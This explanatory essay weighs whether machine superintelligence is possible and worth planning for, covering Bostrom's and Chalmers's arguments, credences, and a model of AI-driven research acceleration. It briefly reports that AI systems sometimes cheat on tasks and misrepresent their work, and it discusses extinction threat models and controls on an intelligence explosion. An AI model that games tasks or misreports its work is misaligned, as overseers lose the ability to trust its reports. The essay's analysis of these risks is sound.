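# Is superintelligence possible, and is it worth planning for when nobody knows the date?

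## What is being claimed

Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of the most capable people, usually imagined in a machine. No such system exists. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about the idea since at least the 1960s, and it has recently become a practical concern. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the AI company Google DeepMind, describes human-level machine intelligence as a concrete ten-year target for many of the largest AI organizations. The report focuses on what might come after that.

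People disagree about whether superintelligence will ever arrive, when it might, and what anyone should do in the meantime. Some hold that it is certain to come, others only that it is possible and likely enough to plan for. These positions can sound alike, but certainty is much harder to establish than possibility, because it requires ruling out every way superintelligence could fail to arrive rather than showing one way it could.

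### Superintelligence and its neighbours

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats the definition from his 2014 book, which is any intellect that greatly exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), made the comparison with the best human brains, in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This report combines the two and uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest.

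Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not have experiences. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not single intellects, and nobody can hold a live conversation with one. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, a system more capable than large organizations of people. A machine that outdid every individual scientist but not a large laboratory could meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs, so people who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible may be thinking of different machines.

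The definition needs the words "virtually all domains" because computers have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess, as Wilks (2019) points out in a lecture critical of Bostrom. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, recalls that some experts in the 1950s thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. The machine that succeeded used a special-purpose algorithm and a fast processor, and it could only play chess. A program can also have weaknesses within its one domain. The online post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish, an engine that beats top grandmasters, scores it as a clear win for White. A superintelligence could have similar weaknesses, since Bostrom's definition does not require it to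 outperform people on every problem.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, objects that intelligence does not lie on a single scale, since caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their own lives. This is a good reason to distrust talk of "more intelligence" in general. The objection is weaker against Bostrom's definition, which compares performance domain by domain, though somebody still has to choose the domains "of interest".

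Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that roughly matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Most arguments about superintelligence treat AGI as an intermediate step, but going from matching people to greatly exceeding them is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, however it works. The term describes effects, whereas "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe abilities, and AI could have such effects without the highest abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend held, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. Work that today's systems can do would become a cheap commodity, which would affect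 jobs, education and politics even if the best systems never improved. Conversely, a superintelligence that its builders tested once and then locked away would not be transformative AI.

### Three kinds of possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. This is a very weak condition. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* accepts that even a machine with supreme ability along every dimension of intelligence is logically possible, but adds that nobody has any idea how to build one. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone can make it. It is practically possible if people, or their machines, could achieve it with methods and resources they could obtain.

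Bostrom's 2014 book describes a reasoner that is logically possible but physically impossible. This ideal Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every way the world could be and revises all of those probabilities perfectly with each observation. The definition is coherent and useful to statisticians, but no computer could run the agent because it would have too many possible worlds to track. Even if each world were just a computer screen floating in empty space, with a thousand by a thousand pixels that are each permanently on or off, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible worlds. That is more than all the computations Bostrom expects ever to take place in the observable universe.

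A Dyson sphere is a vast swarm of satellites around a star that captures most of the star's light. No known physical law forbids launching that many satellites, but nobody has the material, factories or rockets to do it. Whether anyone ever will is a separate question, and Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to.

We can't tell from physics alone whether superintelligence is like a Dyson sphere, which is physically possible but out of reach for a very long time, or whether it is much closer.

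### Four claims that sound alike

Calling superintelligence certain means that nothing will prevent it, not even a war that ends the research, a lasting ban, or an unforeseen technical obstacle. Calling it likely means that it will more probably happen than not, though any of those could still prevent it. Calling it possible means that it could happen, without specifying how probable it is. Saying that it cannot be ruled out is a claim about human knowledge, namely that nobody has shown that it can't happen.

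Saying that something is possible is different from saying that it cannot be ruled out, though people often treat the two claims as the same. For centuries, for example, people tried to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Nobody could rule out a method until 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a fact about pi which implies that none exists. The construction had always been impossible, but before 1882 an honest mathematician would have had to say that it could not be ruled out. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still say that it cannot be ruled out today.

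Careful writers show which claim they are making. Genewein and colleagues write that continued acceleration of AI progress over the next years "cannot be ruled out". Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, writes that it is "possible" that people may one day create a superintelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) goes further, claiming a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it comes, a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow. The probability of both steps happening is the product of these two chances. Someone who gives the first step a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.7 thinks each is likely, but should give only 0.42 to the two together.

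### Credence, and the difference between whether and when

Numbers like these are credences, or degrees of belief in a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A prior is a person's credence before considering a particular piece of evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds for the new credence equal the odds for the prior multiplied by how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

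Suppose two people agree that a laboratory result is four times as probable if superintelligence is achievable as if it is not. One starts with a credence of 0.2 that it is achievable, or odds of 1 to 4, and ends at even odds, a credence of 0.5. The other starts at 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, and ends at odds of 4 to 99, a credence of a little under 0.04. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they still disagree widely because their starting credences were so different.

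No evidence can change a prior probability of exactly 0. Gizmodo gives the example of the mathematician I. J. Good, who did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could still learn from any new data. Evidence can't change a prior of exactly 1 either, which is a reason to use the word "certain" carefully.

Uncertainty about whether something will happen also differs from uncertainty about when. A timeline is a probability distribution over the dates at which a level of AI might arrive, and its probabilities can add up to less than 1 because that level may never arrive. Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, could both put the probability of superintelligence by 2040 at 10% for different reasons. Ada is sure that superintelligence will come and spreads her credence evenly over the hundred years from 2030 to 2130. Ben gives only one chance in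 ten that anyone can build it, but he believes that if anyone can, somebody will have done so by 2040. If 2040 passes without it, Ada will still be sure that it is coming, while Ben will conclude that nobody can build it.

Müller and Bostrom kept the question of whether separate from the question of when in their 2012 and 2013 poll of AI experts. They asked 170 respondents for the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% probability to a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming no major disruption to science. Respondents could answer "never" instead of giving a year. Only 2 did so for the 10% probability, and 28 did for the 90% probability. Almost everyone therefore gave such a machine at least a 10% chance of arriving eventually, but about one in six would not go as high as 90% for any date. The survey's median dates, 2040 for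 a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, leave out the "never" answers, which makes the 90% date in particular look earlier than it otherwise would. In a 2008 postscript to his 1998 paper, Bostrom said he was very uncertain about both questions.

The burden of argument is the duty to give reasons before others accept a claim or take an action. Who carries it depends on the proposal. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* places it on people who would worsen climate change now in the hope that a superintelligence will repair the damage later, and finds their reasons too weak. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that the prospect of an intelligence explosion would deserve the most serious examination even if its probability were only moderately small. A person can accept both positions, because taking a risk may require much stronger reasons than studying one.

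### The intelligence explosion

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Bostrom). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Today the term covers any rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research.

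Good's premises do not quite support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the first machine existed. They imply that the machine would be a better designer, but they leave open how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year and every later doubling takes half as long as the last. Then an endless series of doublings fits into two years, a pattern mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. If every doubling takes a full year, growth is exponential and ability remains finite at every date. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better, progress slows down. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows growth long before the mathematical limit, producing an S-shaped curve. AI systems have only just begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows at what point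 the friction would set in.

Good also judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*. Nobody built one, which counts against Good's sense of timing but doesn't refute a forecast of slightly better than even odds. It also has no bearing on his argument about what such a machine would do. His engineering prediction was better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI developers now build artificial neural networks.

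### Four views

There are four main views on whether superintelligence is possible and worth planning for. The boldest is that it is certain to arrive and only the date is unknown. A more cautious view is that it is possible, and probable enough, given the stakes, to justify planning now. Others believe it is impossible, either because the idea makes no sense or because no machine could reach that level. The last group thinks it is possible but not worth the effort of planning for.

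## Certain, or possible enough to plan for

In two of the four views, superintelligence is possible and people should prepare for it, but the people who hold these views differ in how sure they are that it will arrive. That difference affects how much evidence they need and what they can reasonably ask of others.

### The case for near-certainty

In a February 2025 statement about the Paris AI summit, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted AI systems comparable to a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He thought they could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If they arrive in 2035, he will have been right that they were coming but too confident about when. He was not quite predicting superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a huge population of machines that each match a brilliant person might not include any intellect far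 beyond the best people.

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, went further on 22 November 2026. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. His reasoning starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Wang took this to mean that AI already had more raw intellectual ability than most people need at work (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). It still lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical skill, and over the next two years developers supplied much of that in coding and cybersecurity. Then a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, working with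 the company's Claude model. Wang considers AI research much easier than proving the hypothesis. He concludes that AI could soon automate its own improvement, and that only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" separate today's models from greatly surpassing people in every field.

A lot depends on the proof, which the news site Common Dreams called unverified in its report on Wang's post. Even if the proof is correct, it is an achievement in one field, made with a human mathematician. "Experimentation" could also be a large gap, since a cleverer designer doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner.

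ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that in the same post Wang criticized the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, and that he added the next day that "this path is not inevitable". This is compatible with his saying that superintelligence is "arriving" if the word describes where the industry is heading and its leaders can still change course. Elon Musk went further, announcing on the same day as Wang's first post that superintelligence was already here, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. If Wang is right about the remaining gaps, Musk is wrong, because the usual definition requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains.

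Another, older argument for near-certainty doesn't depend on any particular model. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that people could be surer that a technological "singularity" would come than of how it would come. Ten years later he argued that it would come because technological progress was accelerating, machines that design machines would accelerate it further, and the rewards for getting there first were so large that nobody would hold back. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a reply to the objection that every technology eventually levels off. He agrees, but says that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

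Even if AI can match people, it may not be able to greatly exceed them. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect progress to continue past the human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against a professional to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can add more processors to a computer, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. These are good reasons to doubt that AI must stop at human ability. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won, and few fields allow that kind of practice.

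The best feature of the argument for near-certainty is that it doesn't depend on any particular project succeeding. If ten research programmes each had an independent 30% chance of producing superintelligence, the chance that all ten would fail would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, and more programmes would lower it further. But real programmes are not independent, since a war, a lasting ban or an unforeseen obstacle could stop all of them at once. If the chance of such a shared failure is 10%, the chance of success cannot exceed 90%, however many programmes there are.

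Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, are confident about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, but they decline to say when that will be. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has given them a reputation for certainty, though the "if" in its title makes the claim conditional. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads them as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they call the exact date of dangerous AI a "hard call". They recall that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first test was six years away.

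The comparison to Szilard is flattering because his technology turned out to work, but the distinction is sound. MIRI itself gives only a loose timeline. Its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

### The case from possibility

Nick Bostrom is more cautious in the preface to his 2014 book, where he writes that his argument does not require AI to be on the verge of a big breakthrough, or anyone to be able to predict precisely when one might come. Fisher and Severini find the same caution in a paper he published in 2009. There he made a radically transformed human future depend on current technological trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

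The modest view does not require a low probability. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That outcome requires such AI to exist, so he must give its arrival at least about a 50% chance. He says the number isn't precise and reflects several fundamental debates that remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now. In Tom Reed's account of an interview with him, Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but readily allows that it might take 10 to 20, and hopes that it does.

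The modest view can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible, in the practical sense that people or their machines could build it.
2. The probability that somebody will build it within the planning period is not negligible.
3. The stakes are large.
4. Some useful preparation must start early, before anyone knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive.

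If all four are true, some preparation should start now. None of them includes a date or a claim that superintelligence will come. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much preparation is needed, which could be a few research grants or a major government programme.

People who think superintelligence is impossible deny premise 1 and therefore premise 2. People who think it is possible but not worth planning for must reject one of the other premises. They can deny premise 2 by putting the probability close to zero for any period that a government or company could sensibly plan for. They can deny premise 3 by expecting society to absorb superintelligence much as it absorbed electricity. Or they can deny premise 4 by arguing that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine whose design is still unknown. People who are certain that superintelligence will come accept all four premises but think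 premise 2 greatly understates the probability.

It isn't always clear which premise a critic rejects. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told Common Dreams, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She is rejecting premise 2, but her reason might be that no machine could be superintelligent or that nobody is close to building one. Some economists instead doubt that anyone can know whether premise 2 is true. Fisher and Severini give the example of Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and was sceptical about forecasting further ahead.

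### Evidence that AI could speed up its own development

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent support for premises 2 and 4. Its 22 authors include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They ask whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

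Chan and colleagues begin with how much work AI already does at Anthropic. The share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and has an interest in appearing advanced. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

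Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write) per day. In one set of research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that future systems with expert-level research skills will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and no such systems exist yet.

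Whether a larger workforce would mean faster progress depends on the question that Good's argument left open, which is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a model from economics in which A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast software improves. A higher λ means that extra labour helps more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI does all the research, better software supplies more labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio λ/β, called r, is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

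Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues use the averages of the underlying numbers, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

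However, the estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and progress would fade. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research labour may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and that would bias them downward.

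The calculation leaves out other obstacles that Chan and colleagues discuss. If research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion. Data may run short in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and expensive. Some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say they lack direct evidence on these last two points. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion consistent with what is known, which is a much weaker claim than that one will happen. An explosion could also stop short of superintelligence, or produce systems that are superhuman in mathematics but poor at handling physical objects.

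Chan and colleagues make three recommendations to policymakers. First, governments should find out how far automation has gone, for example by requiring AI companies to report standard measurements and admit outside auditors. Second, they should develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, including limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given time, tools for checking compliance with international agreements, and war games. Third, they should prepare to adapt, with emergency plans, defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and safeguards against the state's misuse of AI. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, which is the main support for premise 4. Many of these measures would stay in reserve until evidence showed they were needed. Chan and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company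 except a favoured one.

### What one gap does to each claim

Certainty is hard to justify because every step of the argument must be secure. Fisher and Severini say that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must believe that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognizable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable must be absolutely sure of all three. Someone who is 95% sure of each belief should be only about 86% sure of all three together, if the beliefs are independent.

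There are respectable reasons to doubt the third belief. Fisher and Severini cite economists whose work suggests that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years across the economy. They also describe Theodore Modis's argument that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for endless acceleration. Either objection could defeat a claim of certainty, but neither shows that superintelligence can't be built, since progress might slow down and still get there, or level off only after passing the human level. Modis's curves have also failed. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

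The claim that superintelligence is possible survives many objections, but it is also a weak claim. Many disasters are possible, and nobody can prepare for all of them. A town that might flood one day has good reason to build a levee and plan an evacuation, but not to move everyone out now. Possibility alone therefore can't justify much without an estimate of probability, which premise 2 provides.

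Certainty can also make some precautions pointless. If superintelligence were inevitable, no ban could prevent it, and the only questions left would be who builds it first and how safely. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls for a worldwide prohibition. Such a ban makes sense only if superintelligence is possible but not inevitable, and if governments could enforce the ban for a long time.

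### The critique of inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that presenting superintelligence as inevitable serves the companies building AI. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Researchers and futurists have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the middle of the twentieth century. He thinks the forecast persists because the date is close enough to justify enormous investment now and far enough away to put off accountability. Investors then fund AGI because it seems near, researchers move to the companies with the money, and other kinds of AI go unfunded. Meanwhile, he says, governments neglect workers whom algorithms already monitor.

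He is right that a human decision can be mistaken for a force of nature. Companies choose to build data centers, and governments choose to permit them. But a forecast can be correct even if it benefits the person who makes it, so we can't judge from his critique how probable superintelligence is. If belief in superintelligence attracts money and talent, it may even make superintelligence more probable. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

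O'Sullivan's complaint about neglected harms also challenges the modest view, because the four premises leave out what else governments could do with the same money and attention.

### A sympathetic forecaster's doubts

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks the risk from advanced AI is real and important, but he distrusts people who are nearly sure of disaster. He once met someone who gave AGI a 96% chance of causing doom by 2070. Disaster requires more than the arrival of superintelligence, so not every doubt about disaster is a doubt about arrival, but several of Sempere's doubts apply to both.

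Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily capable machine would be dangerous, and that steady progress would eventually produce machines far more capable than people. But he doesn't think these limiting cases tell us much about the next few decades, when systems may have only some of the abilities the argument assumes.

A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for worrying about AGI, and no comparable group has spent as long on the case against. People who find the idea silly when they first hear it usually move on to something else. A newcomer who compares the two sides will therefore find the case for worrying much better prepared, whether or not it is right. Sempere's forecasting colleagues compare this with Christian theology, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics.

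He also distinguishes the probability an argument implies from the probability a person should hold after allowing for mistakes in the argument. Suppose a model gives superintelligence a 96% chance of arriving by some date. Someone who is 70% confident in the model, and would put the chance at 30% if it were wrong, should believe 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 76%. This correction matters especially for very high estimates, because most unexpected developments can only lower them.

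Sempere himself estimated about a 40% chance that building advanced, power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He made these estimates before the automation that Chan and colleagues describe, so the 40% may now be too low. His point about the balance of arguments is less dated, because better AI systems don't increase the number of full-time critics.

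### Do advocates act as if they were certain?

Critics often complain that advocates of the modest view argue that superintelligence is possible, then demand action that only certainty could justify. The complaint is fair only in some cases.

That criticism is mostly unfair to Chan and colleagues. Company reports and outside audits are most useful when nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because they would help people find out. Strict limits on AI development would delay progress, but Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider and prepare such limits, and to weigh the harm of that delay. Retellings can leave out their caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first reports them as saying that self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, and notes only further down that they consider one far from certain.

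Irving's call for a pause is more drastic, but it doesn't require certainty either. Most people would stop a project that had a 50% chance of killing everyone. But the experts' disagreement is consistent with a 5% risk as well as a 50% one, and someone who believed the risk was 5% might prefer a milder measure. The case for pausing now therefore depends on Irving's judgments about what AI will be able to do, what its motivations will be and how people will respond, as well as on the experts' disagreement.

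The complaint fits Senator Bernie Sanders better. Common Dreams reports that after Wang's post, Sanders asked whether scientists' concern about potentially catastrophic AI meant that people should do "everything in our power" to prevent it. Taken literally, that sets no limit on what people should sacrifice, and a possibility can't justify unlimited sacrifice.

Fisher and Severini make a subtler version of the complaint against Bostrom. In his 2014 book, he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But according to Fisher and Severini, about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls, and people who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. By relying on the surveys, Bostrom may therefore have accepted some of the confidence he had rejected. This is a good reason to trust the dates less,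 but it doesn't make the probability negligible, and Bostrom had said that his argument did not depend on precise dates.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues for urgent action while staying uncertain. Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI progress will likely become much faster within a year or two. He says this could soon mean billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything, and that the world should probably slow down now. Sempere, whose estimates are lower, says the difference between his numbers and higher ones matters little for most practical purposes, though it makes him somewhat keener on bunkers and other protections that would also help in disasters unrelated to AI.

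## Evidence that superintelligence is possible

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence that one is possible is indirect. The human brain is the best evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, and recent AI systems are the best evidence that people can build at least some of it. The evidence that AI could far surpass the most capable people is more mixed.

### The human brain

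The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about 20 watts of power and consists of ordinary atoms. It enables people to learn calculus, run businesses and comfort friends. The brain is therefore an existence proof, a single example showing that a physical system can have general intelligence, whatever the right account of consciousness turns out to be.

But the human brain is only evidence that human-level intelligence is possible. It doesn't show that people can build an equivalent, or that anything could be far more capable. For thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, people could see from birds that heavy objects can fly. Aeroplanes eventually flew much faster than birds and carried far more, but they still can't feed themselves or land on a twig.

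### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument about the intelligence explosion into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His bar for AI++ is very high, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In outline, the argument runs:

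1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disinclination, active prevention or a disaster like nuclear war.

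Chalmers does not count a lack of ability as a defeater. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted, his conclusion that superintelligence will come unless a defeater prevents it would be trivially true. His argument is wrong if superintelligence turns out to be too hard for people and their machines to build. He admits that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, are unclear. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) points out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which Chalmers's argument doesn't estimate. His argument is therefore better support for the claim that superintelligence is achievable than for the claim that it will arrive.

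Chalmers supports premise 1 with an argument from emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to approximate its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaved like a person would be AI. He judges intelligence here purely by behaviour, so the emulation would not need to be conscious. He also doesn't require it to run on a conventional computer.

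The argument from brain emulation is weakest on whether people will ever be able to emulate a human brain. Chalmers reasons that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes, but simulating a brain atom by atom would take far too much computing to be practical. A practical emulation would have to leave out most of the detail, and nobody knows how much it could safely omit. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map is still far from a working emulation.

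His other argument for premise 1 is based on evolution rather than neuroscience. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster. This is a good reason to think the problem can be solved, but a poor guide to how hard it is, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals to work with. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a further difficulty in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion. Everyone who asks how easily it happens will live on one of those rare planets, so our existence is very weak evidence about the odds.

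Premise 2 requires a way to go beyond human ability, which brain emulation may not provide. Copying a human brain more accurately can bring the copy up to human ability, but not past it. The New Atlantis reports Chalmers's view that going beyond the human level requires an "extendible method", one that people can improve to get a more intelligent product, and that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation qualifies. He thought simulated evolution was the most plausible candidate. The method AI companies use, training large neural networks, looks extendible so far, because developers have repeatedly built more capable systems by using more computing power, more data and better training techniques. That record supports premise 2, although it doesn't guarantee that improvement will continue past human ability in every field.

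Premise 3 is Good's idea that a better designer can design a better designer. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between systems, and he accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that ability could approach infinity within a finite time only if the time needed to design, build and test a better system shrank towards zero. Real systems take some minimum time to build, so Ord expects any such acceleration to end when developers can't shorten that time any further.

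This doesn't refute premise 3, because AI++ requires a very large improvement, not an infinite one. Ord also describes growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date, as when ability A grows according to dA/dt = A log A. A more serious gap is that recent models of self-improvement often measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. Greater efficiency means more artificial workers on the same hardware, which Ord calls a "labour explosion", but these models don't show whether those workers could produce a much more intelligent successor.

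In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody was close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

### Why the human level is unlikely to be a ceiling

Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, even if they could have been more intelligent, and their brains had to run on the food they could find. Bostrom suggests in his 2014 book that people may be close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilization, since our ancestors started one about as soon as they were able to. If so, human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest level that physics allows.

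Differences between people support the same conclusion, though only weakly. The most capable person alive is the best of about eight billion, and a larger population would probably include somebody better. If ability followed a bell curve, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of eight trillion would be only about 7.3. The current human record is therefore not a natural limit, but greatly exceeding it would probably take something other than more people.

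Machines have several physical advantages over brains that could help them reach superintelligence, including speed. Bostrom's book gives a peak firing rate for neurons of about 200 times a second, compared with about 2 billion cycles a second for a computer processor, a ten-million-fold difference that MIRI also cites. Electronics can therefore carry out a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the last, far more quickly than nerve cells can. This doesn't mean that a computer thinks ten million times as fast, because a neuron can combine thousands of inputs each time it fires and tens of billions of neurons work at once.

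Signals also travel faster in machines than in brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal needs a little over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In the same time, light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres. A machine could therefore be much larger than a brain without its parts taking longer to communicate.

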